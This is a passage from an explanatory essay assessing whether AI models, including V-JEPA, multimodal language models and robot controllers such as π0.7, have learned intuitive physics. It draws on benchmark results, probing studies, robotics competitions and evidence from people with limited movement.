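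If the predicted numbers are p₁ to pₙ and the actual ones are a₁ to aₙ, the surprise at one moment is

S = |p₁ − a₁| + |p₂ − a₂| + … + |pₙ − aₙ|.

Suppose two clips show a ball rolling behind a screen. The ball comes out on the other side in one clip but never reappears in the other. Suppose also that a representation contains only three numbers.

| | First number | Second number | Third number | Surprise |
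|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prediction** | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 | |
| **The ball comes out** | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.2 |
| **The ball has vanished** | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.8 |

The impossible clip produces the larger surprise, so the model gets this pair right. A model that guessed would get half the pairs right.

When Garrido and colleagues tested object permanence, V-JEPA's average surprise was about 0.56 for possible clips, and the impossible clip in a pair exceeded its partner by only 0.008 on average. Ordinary differences between scenes were about twice as large. The method still works because the two clips in a pair are identical except for the impossible event. To judge a single clip, the researchers got better results from its peak surprise than from its average, because a busy scene is hard to predict throughout even when nothing impossible happens.

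### What V-JEPA learned by watching

Garrido and colleagues tested V-JEPA on three sets of videos. It was correct on 98 per cent of pairs from IntPhys, a set of simple computer-generated scenes. It scored 66 per cent on GRASP, which is also simulated, and 62 per cent on InfLevel, which uses filmed scenes with real objects. Two multimodal language models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2-VL, scored close to chance, as did VideoMAEv2, a network trained to fill in missing pixels.

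The comparison with the language models is not quite fair, because they can't produce a surprise score. The researchers instead showed them both clips and asked in words which one was impossible. A model might detect that something is wrong and still answer incorrectly. Gemini also declined to choose in 10 to 15 per cent of cases, which the researchers counted as errors. For V-JEPA, they picked the number of past frames that worked best for each physical principle, although they gave the other models similar help.

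A smaller version of V-JEPA did much better on some principles than on others. The table compares it with untrained networks because some of the videos contain accidental clues.

| Principle | Videos | V-JEPA | Untrained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported objects fall off a platform | GRASP | 98% | 58% |
| Objects move along unbroken paths | IntPhys | 86% | 51% |
| Hidden objects still exist | IntPhys | 86% | 51% |
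| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 84% | 52% |
| Dropped objects fall | GRASP | 75% | 55% |
| Objects don't change direction by themselves | GRASP | 62% | 54% |

On GRASP, V-JEPA did not do significantly better than the untrained networks at detecting that an object had changed colour, passed through another object or failed to move when struck. It also failed the solidity and gravity tests in InfLevel, which depend on an earlier scene that shows what the objects are like. V-JEPA can process only three or four seconds of video at a time, but this limit less easily explains its failure on collisions. Garrido and colleagues suggest that it receives too few frames per second, that collisions are rare in its training videos, or that a learner has to push objects around to understand how they interact.

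V-JEPA needed little variety in its training videos. A version trained on only 128 hours of different videos still got more than 70 per cent of the IntPhys pairs right for every principle, although it went through that footage so often that it processed the equivalent of 30 years of video. The kind of video mattered more. Instructional films, such as cookery lessons, gave the best results, while short clips of people moving and throwing things left its score close to chance.

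Garrido and colleagues conclude that a machine can learn intuitive physics by a general method, without built-in core knowledge. Their results support this for permanence, continuity and shape. But they show only that such learning is possible, and infants may learn differently. Solidity is one of the first principles that infants show signs of knowing, but V-JEPA showed no reliable sign of it. If infants learned as V-JEPA does, we would expect them to find solidity difficult too.

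V-JEPA also can't take actions into account when it makes predictions, so it isn't the kind of world model LeCun wants for planning. Researchers had to add actions to its successor before that model could control a robot arm.

### More realistic scenes

A few months later, several of the same researchers at Meta published a harder test, *IntPhys 2* (Bordes, Garrido and colleagues, 2025). They used a video game engine to make 1,416 realistic clips, each about ten seconds long. The clips cover permanence, solidity, continuity and the principle that objects keep their shape and structure. Objects go out of sight for longer than in earlier tests, sometimes because the camera turns away and back.

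Each scene comes in four versions. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path that may or may not have a brick on it, and the ball either changes course or carries straight on. It can carry straight on only if the path is clear, and can change course only if the brick is in the way. Each movement therefore appears in one possible clip and one impossible clip, so a model can't pass by reacting to one kind of movement. This serves the same purpose as the box beside the screen in Baillargeon's experiment with infants.

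| | How it learned | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | Predicting abstract descriptions of video | 98% | 54% |
| V-JEPA 2 | The same, with more video | 87% | 58% |
| Cosmos | Generating future video | 85% | 49% |
| VideoMAEv2 | Filling in missing pixels | 59% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Mainly text, with images and video | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-4o | Mainly text, with images | not tested | 54% |
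| People | | no comparable figure | 96% |

The scores on IntPhys 2 probably overstate the models' ability, because Bordes and colleagues ran most of them about a dozen times with different settings and reported the best result. Rewording the question could greatly change a language model's score, and giving these models more frames usually lowered their scores. The people judged each clip on its own after watching ten normal ones, and the human score of 96 per cent comes from a majority vote among three of them.

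Cosmos's 85 per cent on IntPhys, the older test, also weakens Garrido and colleagues' conclusion that VideoMAEv2 did poorly because it predicts pixels. Bordes and colleagues class Cosmos as a pixel predictor too, because its purpose is to generate video, yet it scored nearly as high as V-JEPA 2.

Limited memory is one likely reason the models' performance fell so sharply on IntPhys 2. A network that handles a few seconds at a time may lose track of a hidden object even if it would otherwise expect the object to return. For a robot, though, forgetting a hidden cup is as much of a problem as never expecting it to be there. The moving camera isn't the main cause, because the models also did badly when the camera stayed still, as it did in the older tests.

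The 96 per cent score came from adults, and nobody knows how a five-month-old would do on IntPhys 2. The infant experiments used a few objects on a bare stage, so V-JEPA's 98 per cent on simple scenes may be a better comparison with what infants have demonstrated than its 54 per cent on realistic ones. On a separate set of IntPhys videos, Garrido and colleagues found that V-JEPA did at least as well as people recruited online.

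### A child's view

V-JEPA might fail because it is trained on the wrong videos. Internet videos are edited shots of things someone thought worth filming, whereas a child sees the same kitchen every day from a low angle and chooses where to look. Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, tested this by training a V-JEPA model on SAYCam, 472 hours of video from cameras that three children wore on their heads between the ages of 6 and 32 months.

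On IntPhys 2 the model scored 50 per cent, which is no better than guessing. A V-JEPA model that had watched 128 hours of instructional films scored 54 per cent, and a pixel-filling network trained on the children's videos scored 53 per cent. V-JEPA 2 scored 52 per cent, although it had watched more than 3,600 times as much video as the children's cameras recorded. It scored higher in the tests by Bordes and colleagues.

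The children's videos were not enough for this kind of network to pass this test. Every model scored close to chance, so the results don't show whether such videos are better or worse than internet films. The older IntPhys videos would have been a more informative test, since a V-JEPA model trained on the same 128 hours of films could solve those.

Su and colleagues point out that 472 hours is far less than a child sees, but infants already react to some impossible events at about ten weeks, when they have been awake for little more than 472 hours. The more serious limitation is that the recordings begin at six months, when the children would already have had many of these expectations for months. The cameras also did not record what the children felt or how they meant to move. Su and colleagues suspect that a learner needs to connect what it sees with its own movements, and suggest adding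 data from motion sensors. If that produced a large improvement and the same amount of extra video did not, it would be good evidence that having a body is important.

### Information the models may not use

A model may have learned more than its predictions and answers show. To check, researchers run the unchanged model on clips they have labelled possible or impossible, and train a small program, called a *probe*, to predict each clip's label from the model's internal activity. If the probe succeeds on new clips, that activity must contain something that distinguishes possible clips from impossible ones.

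Esmati, Nath and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Hand of Physics*, probed three systems that generate video by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. They ran this process backwards from existing clips to find the internal activity that corresponded to each one. For the best generator, WAN, a probe of this activity classified 81 per cent of individual IntPhys and InfLevel clips correctly, compared with 71 per cent for V-JEPA 2. A probe of the compressed video that goes into the generators did no better than chance, so the information must arise inside the generators.

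This counts against the idea that a machine has to predict in abstract representations to learn physics. LeCun may still be right that generating every detail wastes computing power, but a generative model can learn physical regularities anyway. On IntPhys 2, however, the probes scored only about 55 to 68 per cent, regardless of how the model had learned.

*How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (Punzo, Caselli and colleagues, 2026) reports scores that look higher, although its marking was stricter. A probe passed a scene only if it rated both physically possible clips above both impossible ones. Guessing would succeed about 17 per cent of the time, because there are six ways to choose two clips out of four. With a probe that could follow changes over time, VideoMAE scored 74 per cent, V-JEPA 2 scored 66 and the video generator LTX scored 48. With a simpler probe, none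 of the models scored above 51 per cent.

Those figures come from only 51 scenes, and V-JEPA 2's score varied widely when the researchers retrained the probe. Punzo and colleagues found no training method that was best overall. With a powerful probe, some of the score may also come from the probe's own training on several hundred labelled clips rather than from the model.

Information that a probe can read may have no effect on what a model does. Esmati and colleagues tested this by disrupting one layer of a video generator at a time. Disrupting the layers that the probe read most easily did not generally reduce the videos' plausibility the most. Video generators also still produce impossible events. So the models, like young infants, have picked up some physics that they don't reliably apply.

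### Early and late abilities

Multimodal language models can answer questions, so researchers can test them on a wider range of abilities. In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) put 1,503 questions about pictures and videos to 230 models. Their test, CoreCognition, covers twelve abilities, ordered by the stage at which Piaget thought children acquire them. In one set of questions, a ball is under one of several cups, the cups change places, and the model has to say where the ball is.

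The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of the abilities. GPT-4o and o1 are OpenAI models from 2024, and o1 reasons at length before it answers.

| Ability | Stage | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing that hidden objects still exist | Early | 88 | 53 | 57 |
| Telling where one object ends and another begins | Early | 86 | 87 | 79 |
| Intuitive physics | Middle | 92 | 59 | 75 |
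| Working out what someone else can see | Middle | 92 | 43 | 55 |
| Working out how a mechanism moves | Late | 88 | 78 | 85 |
| Understanding what someone intends | Late | 82 | 85 | 88 |
| Choosing and using tools | Late | 92 | 97 | 98 |

Models generally did worse on the earlier abilities than on the later ones, whereas people did well on both. The pattern has exceptions, such as GPT-4o finding the edges of objects as well as people did. The high scores for tool use don't show that models can use tools, because a model can pick the right tool from a list if it has learned what people use that tool for.

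Larger models were better at the late abilities, but size helped significantly less with seven of the nine early and middle ones. Larger models were worse at working out what someone else can see. Models trained to reason at length did not do significantly better than similar models without that training on ten of the twelve abilities. If these trends continued, making models larger would not be enough to remove the weakness.

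Li and colleagues also compared scores across models. If the late abilities depended on the early ones, a model that was bad at tracking hidden objects should also be bad at the skills that build on this. They list as a finding that early and late abilities are not correlated, but their detailed results show a weak correlation. They take this to mean, as Luo and colleagues did, that the models' advanced skills have no proper foundation. The same results could also mean that a machine can acquire the later skills in a different way.

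However, they also found that scores on most of the twelve abilities predicted scores on 26 public tests of multimodal models, though that may only mean that better models are better at most things. Intuitive physics was one of two exceptions, so these data give little reason to think that a model needs it to do well on such tests.

Li and colleagues tested whether correct answers reflected understanding by altering 45 of the questions so that the wording stayed the same but the right answer was reversed. Someone who understands the question should get both versions right. Many models, including GPT-4o, did well on the originals and badly on the altered versions, which suggests that they had recognised a familiar kind of picture. Accuracy rose by more than six percentage points when the researchers described the concept behind a question before asking it, so the models' scores without this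 help may understate what they can do.

### Seeing what usually happens

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined the reliance on familiar patterns more closely in *From Priors to Perception*. They made pairs of similar videos in which one event goes as a viewer would expect and the other doesn't. In some pairs the unexpected event is impossible, such as a campfire burning under water. In others it is merely unusual, such as a ball rolling towards a row of dominoes but missing them.

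GPT-4o made mistakes in both situations. When the dominoes fell without anything touching them, it said the ball had passed its energy to them. When the ball missed and the dominoes stayed up, it overlooked the gap and said the ball had knocked them over. Another model, VideoLLaMA3, made similar mistakes with the video but identified the gap when the researchers asked about a single frame, so the mistakes didn't come from an inability to detect it. Training VideoLLaMA3 on physics questions made its answers worse, because it used correct concepts to explain in more detail a collision that hadn't happened.

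To get a pair right, a model had to judge both videos correctly, which guessing would achieve a quarter of the time. GPT-4o got 31 per cent of pairs right and Gemini 2.5 Flash 33 per cent. Neither got any of the pairs right in which objects appeared from nowhere or vanished, although there were few such pairs.

Training reduced this weakness. Zhao and colleagues trained two small models on 660 pairs of videos, with written explanations that first described what was visible and then gave a verdict. One model improved from 14 to 42 per cent and the other from 13 to 46, putting both ahead of GPT-4o. They also improved on IntPhys 2, which makes it less likely that they had only learned the peculiarities of the training videos. Both still failed on more than half the pairs, but the improvement shows that a model built on language can learn to make more use of visual information without a new design.

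### Core knowledge in puzzles

The newest commercial model in any of these tests is Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 2025. More recent evidence comes from ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that assume core knowledge of objects, number, space and the like but require very little knowledge of language or culture. In the third version, ARC-AGI-3, the player explores a simple game-like world without instructions and must work out its rules and goal. People can solve all the environments. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI score was 0.5 per cent in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's Astra had reached 62.7 per cent with the same harness, the software that connects a model to the game.

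That is a very large improvement in six months, and it came from a model in the language-first tradition, so it is risky to assume that current models share GPT-4o's weaknesses. But these puzzles use shapes in an artificial world with invented rules. A model could become good at discovering such rules without learning that a real cup is solid, so the result doesn't replace a test of current models on IntPhys 2.

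### Whether language-first training is to blame

The best evidence against language-first training is V-JEPA's lead over the language models on simple scenes, but that lead depends on comparing V-JEPA's prediction error with the language models' answers in words. On realistic scenes, V-JEPA 2 is only two percentage points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The failures are therefore common to models from 2024 and 2025, whether they learned from text, by filling in missing pixels or by predicting abstract representations.

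Relying on expectations may not be a fault particular to language models. A ball that rolls towards dominoes nearly always knocks them down in films as well as in stories, so a network trained only on video would probably predict the same thing. The studies by Zhao and by Li and their colleagues included no such network for comparison.

Researchers could separate the causes by training two networks of the same size on the same videos, adding a large amount of text to the training of one, and giving both the same surprise tests and probes. Language-first training would be at fault if the added text made the network worse at physics, or if a network trained on text first never caught up after training on the same videos. If the text made no difference, engineers would do better to work on memory and on learning from action.

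Premise 2 is thus broadly true of the language models researchers have tested, at least for realistic scenes. But it gives little support to the claim that engineers should replace language models with video-trained world models, because those models fail the same test.

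## Why robots lag behind language models

Robots have to apply knowledge of physics when they act, while the video and language models that did badly on IntPhys 2 only had to judge clips. Robots improved quickly in 2026, but even the best still fail at about half of ordinary household tasks in the most demanding tests.

### Success rates in late 2026

In the BEHAVIOR Challenge, an annual competition, a simulated robot with wheels and two arms does household tasks that range from turning on a radio to cooking a meal. It must finish within one and a half times the average time people took when they steered the same robot by remote control. In 2026 the leading entries each attempted 20 versions of each of 100 tasks. The winner completed 48.2 per cent of its 2,000 attempts (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026, *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K*). The 2025 winner completed 12.4 per cent in a contest with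 50 tasks and a longer time limit.

He and colleagues came second in 2026. In their own tests on the 50 tasks from 2025, their system completed 38.1 per cent of attempts, more than three times the 11.2 per cent that the previous year's winner had managed.

Most results with real robots come from the companies that make the robots or their software. Physical Intelligence, for example, took up the challenges that Benjie Holson set in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. Holson had argued that folding laundry happens to suit current techniques and doesn't show that a robot can do anything else, so he asked for harder tasks, such as using a key and washing a greasy pan. *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) describes how the company trained its π0.6 model further on each task, usually with less than nine hours of new data. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) tested the company's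 next model on tasks the model had not been specifically trained for. Salvador (2026) reports in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that Figure, which makes humanoid robots, sent them into 30 unfamiliar homes to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds.

| Test | Setting | Whole tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Robot Olympics, December 2025 | Real robots, extra training for each task | 52% |
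| π0.7, April 2026 | Real robots, familiar tasks | Often above 90% |
| π0.7, April 2026 | Real robots, new tasks or a familiar task on a new robot | 60–80% |
| Figure's Helix 2.5, September 2026 | Real humanoids, 30 unfamiliar homes | 56% |
| BEHAVIOR winner, 2026 | Simulated robot, 100 tasks | 48% |

These figures can't be compared directly, because each test used different tasks. Ai and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't be sure their new tasks were really new, since the training data contain so many scenes that some may be similar. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) is a more independent check. Evaluators at seven academic institutions ran more than 600 paired trials of seven controllers on real robots. But the trials rank the controllers against one another, so they don't show how any of them compares with a person.

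Averages also hide large differences between tasks. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) reports that a system in the BEHAVIOR simulator succeeded in all ten attempts at cooking hot dogs but in only two of ten at cooking bacon. It still achieved 61 per cent of the bacon task's sub-goals on average, so it often did much of the job without finishing.

Fewer figures are available for how fast robots work and how much of the time they work without help. A laundry robot running π0.6 worked by itself 92 per cent of the time, and another robot packed 165 items an hour in a warehouse, according to RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026). The laundry robot therefore needs a person's help for about five minutes an hour. That may be good enough for a business with staff watching several robots, but it would be tiresome at home.

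### How a vision-language-action model works

π0.7 is a *vision-language-action model*, a robot controller built on a multimodal language model that outputs movements. It has about 5 billion parameters and works as follows.

1. Cameras on the robot's body and wrists supply images, including up to six frames from the last few seconds. The model also receives the positions of the robot's joints.
2. A multimodal language model processes the images together with an instruction, such as "pick up the peeler".
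3. A smaller network, called the action expert, uses the language model's internal activity to choose movements. It starts with random numbers and refines them in five passes into a sequence of 50 motor commands.
4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands. Meanwhile, the model works out a new sequence from fresh images.

Most of the robots take 50 commands a second, so one sequence covers a second of movement, and the robot follows it for half a second at most before the next one replaces it. The model learns mainly from recordings of people steering robots. Training adjusts its parameters until its commands resemble the ones the operators gave. In symbols, it estimates

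P(next 50 commands | recent images, joint positions, instruction).

The formula for a robot controller trained on human operators' commands has the same form as the formula for a language model. It gives the commands that usually follow in a given situation, but doesn't predict what those commands will do. Such a controller reaches for a cup because operators reached for cups in similar scenes, whether or not it could predict the result.

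π0.7 adds some prediction. A separate image generator, which Ai and colleagues call a lightweight world model, draws what the scene should look like a few seconds later, and the controller uses the picture as a target. This helped most when an instruction went against habit. The training data included robots moving food from a fridge to a microwave but never the reverse, and the generated pictures were critical to success when the researchers asked for the reverse.

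### How V-JEPA 2 plans a movement

LeCun's alternative is to plan with a world model, as *V-JEPA 2* (2025) does. Someone gives the robot a picture of the desired result, such as a cup on a plate. The network converts the picture into an abstract description and predicts the description that each possible movement would lead to. The robot then starts the movement whose predicted description is closest to the picture's.

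The main advantage, according to the survey *World Models* (2026), is that the robot needs no demonstrations of the particular task and no reward for completing it. The drawback is that someone has to supply the picture, which is easy for a cup on a plate but hard for "clean the kitchen". The published result is also modest, since the robot arms only picked up objects and put them down, whereas π0.7 can make espresso and fold laundry. The two systems did different tasks, so these results don't show which method would do better with the same data and robot.

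A third design, the *world-action model*, combines the two by generating the next few moments of video and the robot's commands together. He and colleagues built their BEHAVIOR entry on one called Cosmos 3, and the third-place team also used a world-action model.

### A language model at the controls

Some teams have tried to do without a specially trained robot controller. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin et al., 2026) describes a BEHAVIOR Challenge entry that used a vision-language-action model but handed 14 tasks to OpenAI's Astra because the team's own model did badly at them.

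Astra first practised each task on training versions. It could save the simulated scene before a difficult part and restore it to try again, and it could compare its movements with recordings of people. The practice produced a long conversation and a set of notes that Astra could use in the test, but it didn't change the model's parameters. During the test, Astra could no longer save or restore the scene. It examined camera images, measured distances and set one goal at a time, such as a position for the gripper. Ordinary control software then calculated how to move the joints.

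On these 14 tasks, Astra achieved 64 per cent of the sub-goals on average, against 11 per cent for the vision-language-action model. The comparison favours Astra because Larchenko and colleagues chose some of the tasks after seeing it do better on them. The simulation also paused while Astra was computing. A typical attempt took about 17 times as long as the simulated events and cost tens of dollars. The simulated cameras measured distance to within about a thousandth of a millimetre, which real cameras can't do.

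Another team tested Astra on all 100 tasks, with one attempt at each, according to He and colleagues. It completed 37 per cent within the official limit on movements, but preparation and testing took an average of more than 400 minutes per task. *RoboHarness* (2026) tested a smaller language model on five versions of each task. With instructions that a person had written for each task, the model beat the top two entries of 2025 at picking up rubbish but did worse than both at turning on a radio.

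These experiments show that a model not designed for the physical world can work out much of what a household task requires, at least in simulation. It can't yet do so quickly or cheaply, and it relies on other software to turn its decisions into movements.

### Too little data

*Physical AI* (2026), an overview from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, says that the field has yet to agree on its core challenges. The most common explanation for why robots lag is that they have far less to learn from than language models do.

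Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, put the gap at 100,000 years in a 2025 article. That is roughly how long one person would need to read the text that a large language model learns from. The figure follows if the model learns from 13 trillion words and the person reads 240 words a minute without ever stopping:

13 trillion ÷ 240 ≈ 54 billion minutes ≈ 103,000 years.

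The demonstrations for the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge last about 1,950 hours, or 81 days. A thousand robots working day and night would need about a century to record 103,000 years of experience, which is about 460,000 times as much.

An hour of robot video contains far more data than an hour of reading. If the robot's cameras supplied 1.7 million bytes a second, the rate LeCun uses for a child's eyes, 1,950 hours of recordings would come to about 12 trillion bytes, or roughly an eighth of his estimate for all the text on the internet. The recordings therefore look tiny in hours but substantial in bytes, and neither unit measures how much a robot can learn from them.

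Experiments that change the training data are better evidence. In the Robot Olympics, Physical Intelligence also trained an ordinary multimodal language model on the new tasks, without the earlier robot training that π0.6 had received. It completed none of them and made 9 per cent of the required progress on average, compared with 72 per cent for π0.6. Figure's robots completed 56 per cent of their trials with the company's data on human behaviour and 9 per cent without it. Figure plans to spend a billion dollars within a year paying people to film themselves doing chores (Koetsier, 2026, *Figure’s Billion-Dollar Physical AI Bet Delivered A 6X Jump*). Both companies want to show that their data are valuable, but the differences are very large.

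Variety in training data matters as well as quantity. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the most varied fifth of its robot data and another without a random fifth. The first did much worse on new tasks, although both had lost the same amount of data.

The data explanation doesn't account for everything. BEHAVIOR supplies 200 demonstrations of each task, nearly 20 hours per task on average, and the best system still fails half the time. A person would need far less instruction to learn to put away the shopping. Either the robots learn inefficiently or the demonstrations lack something important. Larchenko and colleagues suggest that the recordings include too few examples of people making a mistake and recovering from it.

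Robots also still need fresh data. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) explains that the company's partners improve a robot by collecting demonstrations of their own task, training the model on them, and using its failures to decide what to record next. One partner spent four days doing this to get a robot to smooth the edges of a small part. That is quick by industrial standards, but a general household robot would be impractical if its owner had to spend four days training it for every new appliance.

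### Touch and hands

Rodney Brooks, who built the insect-like robots at MIT, thinks companies are collecting the wrong kind of data. In his 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, he argues that video can't teach a robot to use its hands because people rely heavily on touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. Brooks describes an experiment in which a person with numbed fingertips took several times as long to pick up and light a match, even though the person could still see and had decades of practice.

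Brooks also argues that earlier successes in speech and image recognition depended on engineers who knew how to capture the right signals. Nobody has comparable experience with recording touch. If he is right, a billion dollars' worth of videos of chores will leave out much of the information a robot needs, because video doesn't show how hard a hand is squeezing.

The best evidence for his view would be a comparison of two robots with the same cameras and training, only one of which had touch sensors. If he is right, that one should do much better at delicate tasks and about equally well at simple ones. The 2026 results don't include such a comparison, but they show that hardware sets some limits. In the Robot Olympics, Physical Intelligence's robot could not turn a shirt sleeve the right way out because its gripper was too wide to fit inside. It could peel an orange only with a tool, which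 broke the rules.

A comparison with human operators suggests that hardware matters even for some tasks a robot can do. Ai and colleagues asked ten experienced operators to fold a shirt with a large industrial robot they had never used for that task. They succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time. The control model π0.7, which also hadn't been trained on examples of that robot folding laundry, succeeded 80 per cent of the time. The operators had human intelligence and long experience of folding shirts, so their failures must have come largely from the grippers, the controls or lack of practice with that robot. A more intelligent controller might therefore not have done much better than π0.7 without improved equipment.

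Other results suggest that touch isn't essential for most housework. π0.7 peels vegetables and folds laundry with simple two-fingered grippers, guided by cameras and joint positions. In the BEHAVIOR simulator, people completed the tasks by steering the same robot that now fails at half of them on its own, so its body can't be the main reason for those failures. Real objects are harder to manipulate than simulated ones, however, and a robot that handles towels well may still crush a raspberry.

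### Small errors over long tasks

A robot might have adequate data and hands but still fail because household tasks have so many steps. Suppose that a task has 100 steps, that the robot gets each one right 99 per cent of the time, and that any mistake ruins the task. The chance of finishing is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37 per cent.

To finish nine times out of ten, the robot could fail at only about one step in 950. It could make more mistakes than that if it repaired most of them. If it failed at one step in 100 but noticed and repaired nine out of ten of those failures, only one step in 1,000 would go wrong permanently, and it would finish about 90 per cent of the time.

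The same arithmetic applies to a language model that writes a long proof or program, but the model can discard a bad attempt, which a robot often can't do. Errors can also pass from one step to the next without any obvious failure. For example, a robot may put down a pan successfully but leave it out of reach of the next movement.

If accumulated errors are the main problem, robots should be able to do most of the individual steps, and the same robot should sometimes succeed and sometimes fail at the same task. He and colleagues found a similar pattern. Their final system completed about 41 per cent of its attempts in their own tests. When they counted the best result for each version of a task across all their earlier experiments, the figure rose to 79.5 per cent. Some of those successes will have been lucky, and the experiments used different settings. Still, most of the tasks could be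 completed by at least one version of the system, though not consistently.

Larchenko and colleagues also report that many attempts end after a single failed grasp, so they tried to teach their model to recover. After training on recoveries, a version specialised in turning on a radio succeeded in between 60 and 75 per cent of attempts, up from about 50 per cent. On a coffee-making task, the average share of sub-goals completed rose from 27 to 37 per cent with human corrections, but that difference could have been chance. In another experiment, a language model monitored the robot and called Astra when the robot got stuck. The researchers found no improvement that they could attribute to Astra.

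Small errors that add up over many steps don't explain all the failures. Larchenko and colleagues' vision-language-action model scored zero on eight of the 100 tasks, which means it achieved no sub-goals in them. A robot that was 99 per cent reliable at every step would achieve some sub-goals, so the model must have lacked a skill it needed from the start.

This explanation is compatible with the others, since better data, touch sensors or a world model might all reduce the number of mistakes. It also helps explain why robots can improve steadily without becoming useful. Raising the success rate per step from 99 to 99.9 per cent looks like a small gain in a laboratory, but it raises the chance of completing a 100-step task from about 37 to 90 per cent.

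### A missing world model

LeCun argues that today's robot controllers can only imitate because they can't predict the results of their actions. If he is right, controllers built on language models should stop improving even as they get more robot data, and adding prediction should help a great deal.

Robots built on language models have kept improving so far. Larchenko and colleagues kept the basic design of the vision-language-action model that won in 2025 and mainly trained it for longer on more tasks. Its average score rose from 26 to 37 per cent of sub-goals on the same 50 tasks, although it had a quarter less time to finish them. They also fixed bugs and made other changes, so more training doesn't account for all of the gain. *Openpi Comet* (2025), which describes the 2025 runner-up, reports that performance improved with scale at both stages of training. In a post published by Physical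 Intelligence, a company that uses its models for packing says that each generation has been clearly faster and more reliable than the last, "with no signs of slowing down". These gains count against the claim that a language model is the wrong foundation for a robot, but they don't prove that progress will continue until robots are reliable.

The evidence on prediction is more favourable to LeCun. In the 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, the two world-action models completed 41.2 and 39.6 per cent of their attempts, while the best entry listed as a vision-language-action model completed 28.9 per cent. π0.7 also performed better with generated pictures of its next goal. But the challenge entries differed in much more than video prediction. The basic world-action model built by He and colleagues completed only 21.3 per cent of its attempts before they added specialised modules for groups of tasks and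 for skills such as opening and closing, and improved how it tracked progress and timed movements.

Prediction may also help for a different reason from the one LeCun gives. He and colleagues cite an experiment called Fast-WAM, in which removing video prediction from training hurt performance more than removing it while the robot was working. Learning to predict apparently improved the controller's representation of what it saw, even if it never compared the results of different actions before choosing one. This supports LeCun's emphasis on learning from video, but not his claim that an agent needs to plan by predicting the outcomes of its actions.

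The successful systems don't follow LeCun's design in other respects either. Cosmos 3 generates detailed video, which he considers wasteful, and it handles language as well as images and actions. Astra did well on tasks that a trained robot controller had failed, without a separate world model. During practice, though, it could save a scene, test an action and go back, so the simulator did some of what LeCun would have a world model do. A robot in a real kitchen can't do this, so it would have to make its own predictions or break more things.

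These results suggest that prediction is useful in training robots, but not that it has to come before language. The data explanation has the most direct support, because changing the data while keeping the rest of the system similar has produced the largest differences. LeCun could still be right about the last stretch, from robots that usually succeed to robots that people can leave unsupervised at home. Researchers could test this by giving a world-action model and a vision-language-action model the same robot, language training and demonstrations, then adding more demonstrations in stages. If only the world-action model kept improving, imitation would have reached its limit, but if both kept improving at the same rate, then robots would need more experience.

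## Whether general reasoning depends on physical skill

The third premise of the argument is that general intelligence requires physical ability. Robots' trouble with housework is evidence against the general intelligence of today's AI only if this premise is true. If reasoning depended on moving around and handling objects, people who have never been able to do so should reason badly, and machines without bodies should fail at abstract work.

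### Children who can barely move

Spinal muscular atrophy destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles. Babies with type 1, a severe form, become weak in their first six months and never learn to sit without support. Zappa, LoMauro and colleagues (2021), in *Intellectual abilities, language comprehension, speech, and motor function in children*, reviewed the records of 22 Italian children with type 1, aged 3 to 11. Ten had never been able to hold up their heads.

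The children had taken Raven's matrices, a test in which a child picks the missing piece of a pattern from six options. Children normally point to their answer, but here the examiner pointed to each option in turn and the child signalled yes or no, if necessary with only the eyes or eyebrows.

The children's median IQ was 120, compared with a population average of 100, and none scored below 100. The ten who could not hold up their heads did as well as the rest. The two oldest, aged 10 and 11, could not speak and scored 3 and 4 out of 64 on a movement test, but both had an IQ of 110. Thirteen children also took a grammar test, in which they matched sentences to pictures, and scored in the normal range.

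The median for all children with the disease is probably below 120. The clinic had seen 74 children with type 1, but the study left out those who could not reliably signal yes or no, those with epilepsy or respiratory failure, and those with incomplete records.

Other studies have found more problems. *Cognitive and neurodevelopmental outcomes in spinal muscular atrophy* (Gnazzo, Pisanò and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 23 studies and concluded that people with milder types generally have normal intelligence, but that results for type 1 vary widely. In one study of 20 children with type 1 who had received modern treatments, 11 scored below 85, compared with about one in six people in the general population. In another, 12 untreated children did worse than healthy children at matching pairs of pictures, even though they could answer with their eyes.

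The low scores have several possible causes. Many tests require a child to speak or handle objects, so they may underestimate how well these children reason. The protein that people with the disease lack is also active in the brain, so the disease may affect thinking directly. Children who can't move also explore less and meet fewer people, and if that explains the low scores, physical experience does help reasoning to develop. The studies don't separate these causes. But some children with almost no movement reason well, so good reasoning doesn't require much movement.

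### Missing limbs and missing sight

Having a body should matter most for understanding other people's physical actions. According to an influential theory, people recognise an action by imitating it in the motor areas of their brains. Someone born without arms has never played the violin, so they can't imitate a violinist in this way. *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions* (Vannuscorps and Caramazza, 2023) tested the theory on eight people born with missing or severely shortened arms and 27 other adults.

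When an actress mimed actions such as cutting with scissors, both groups needed to see about the same amount of video to name them. In a harder test, the researchers showed an actor only as 12 moving dots of light. The table gives the typical number of actions each group named correctly, out of 20. The results for dots leave out one participant who also had no legs.

| | People born without typical arms | Other adults |
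|---|---|---|
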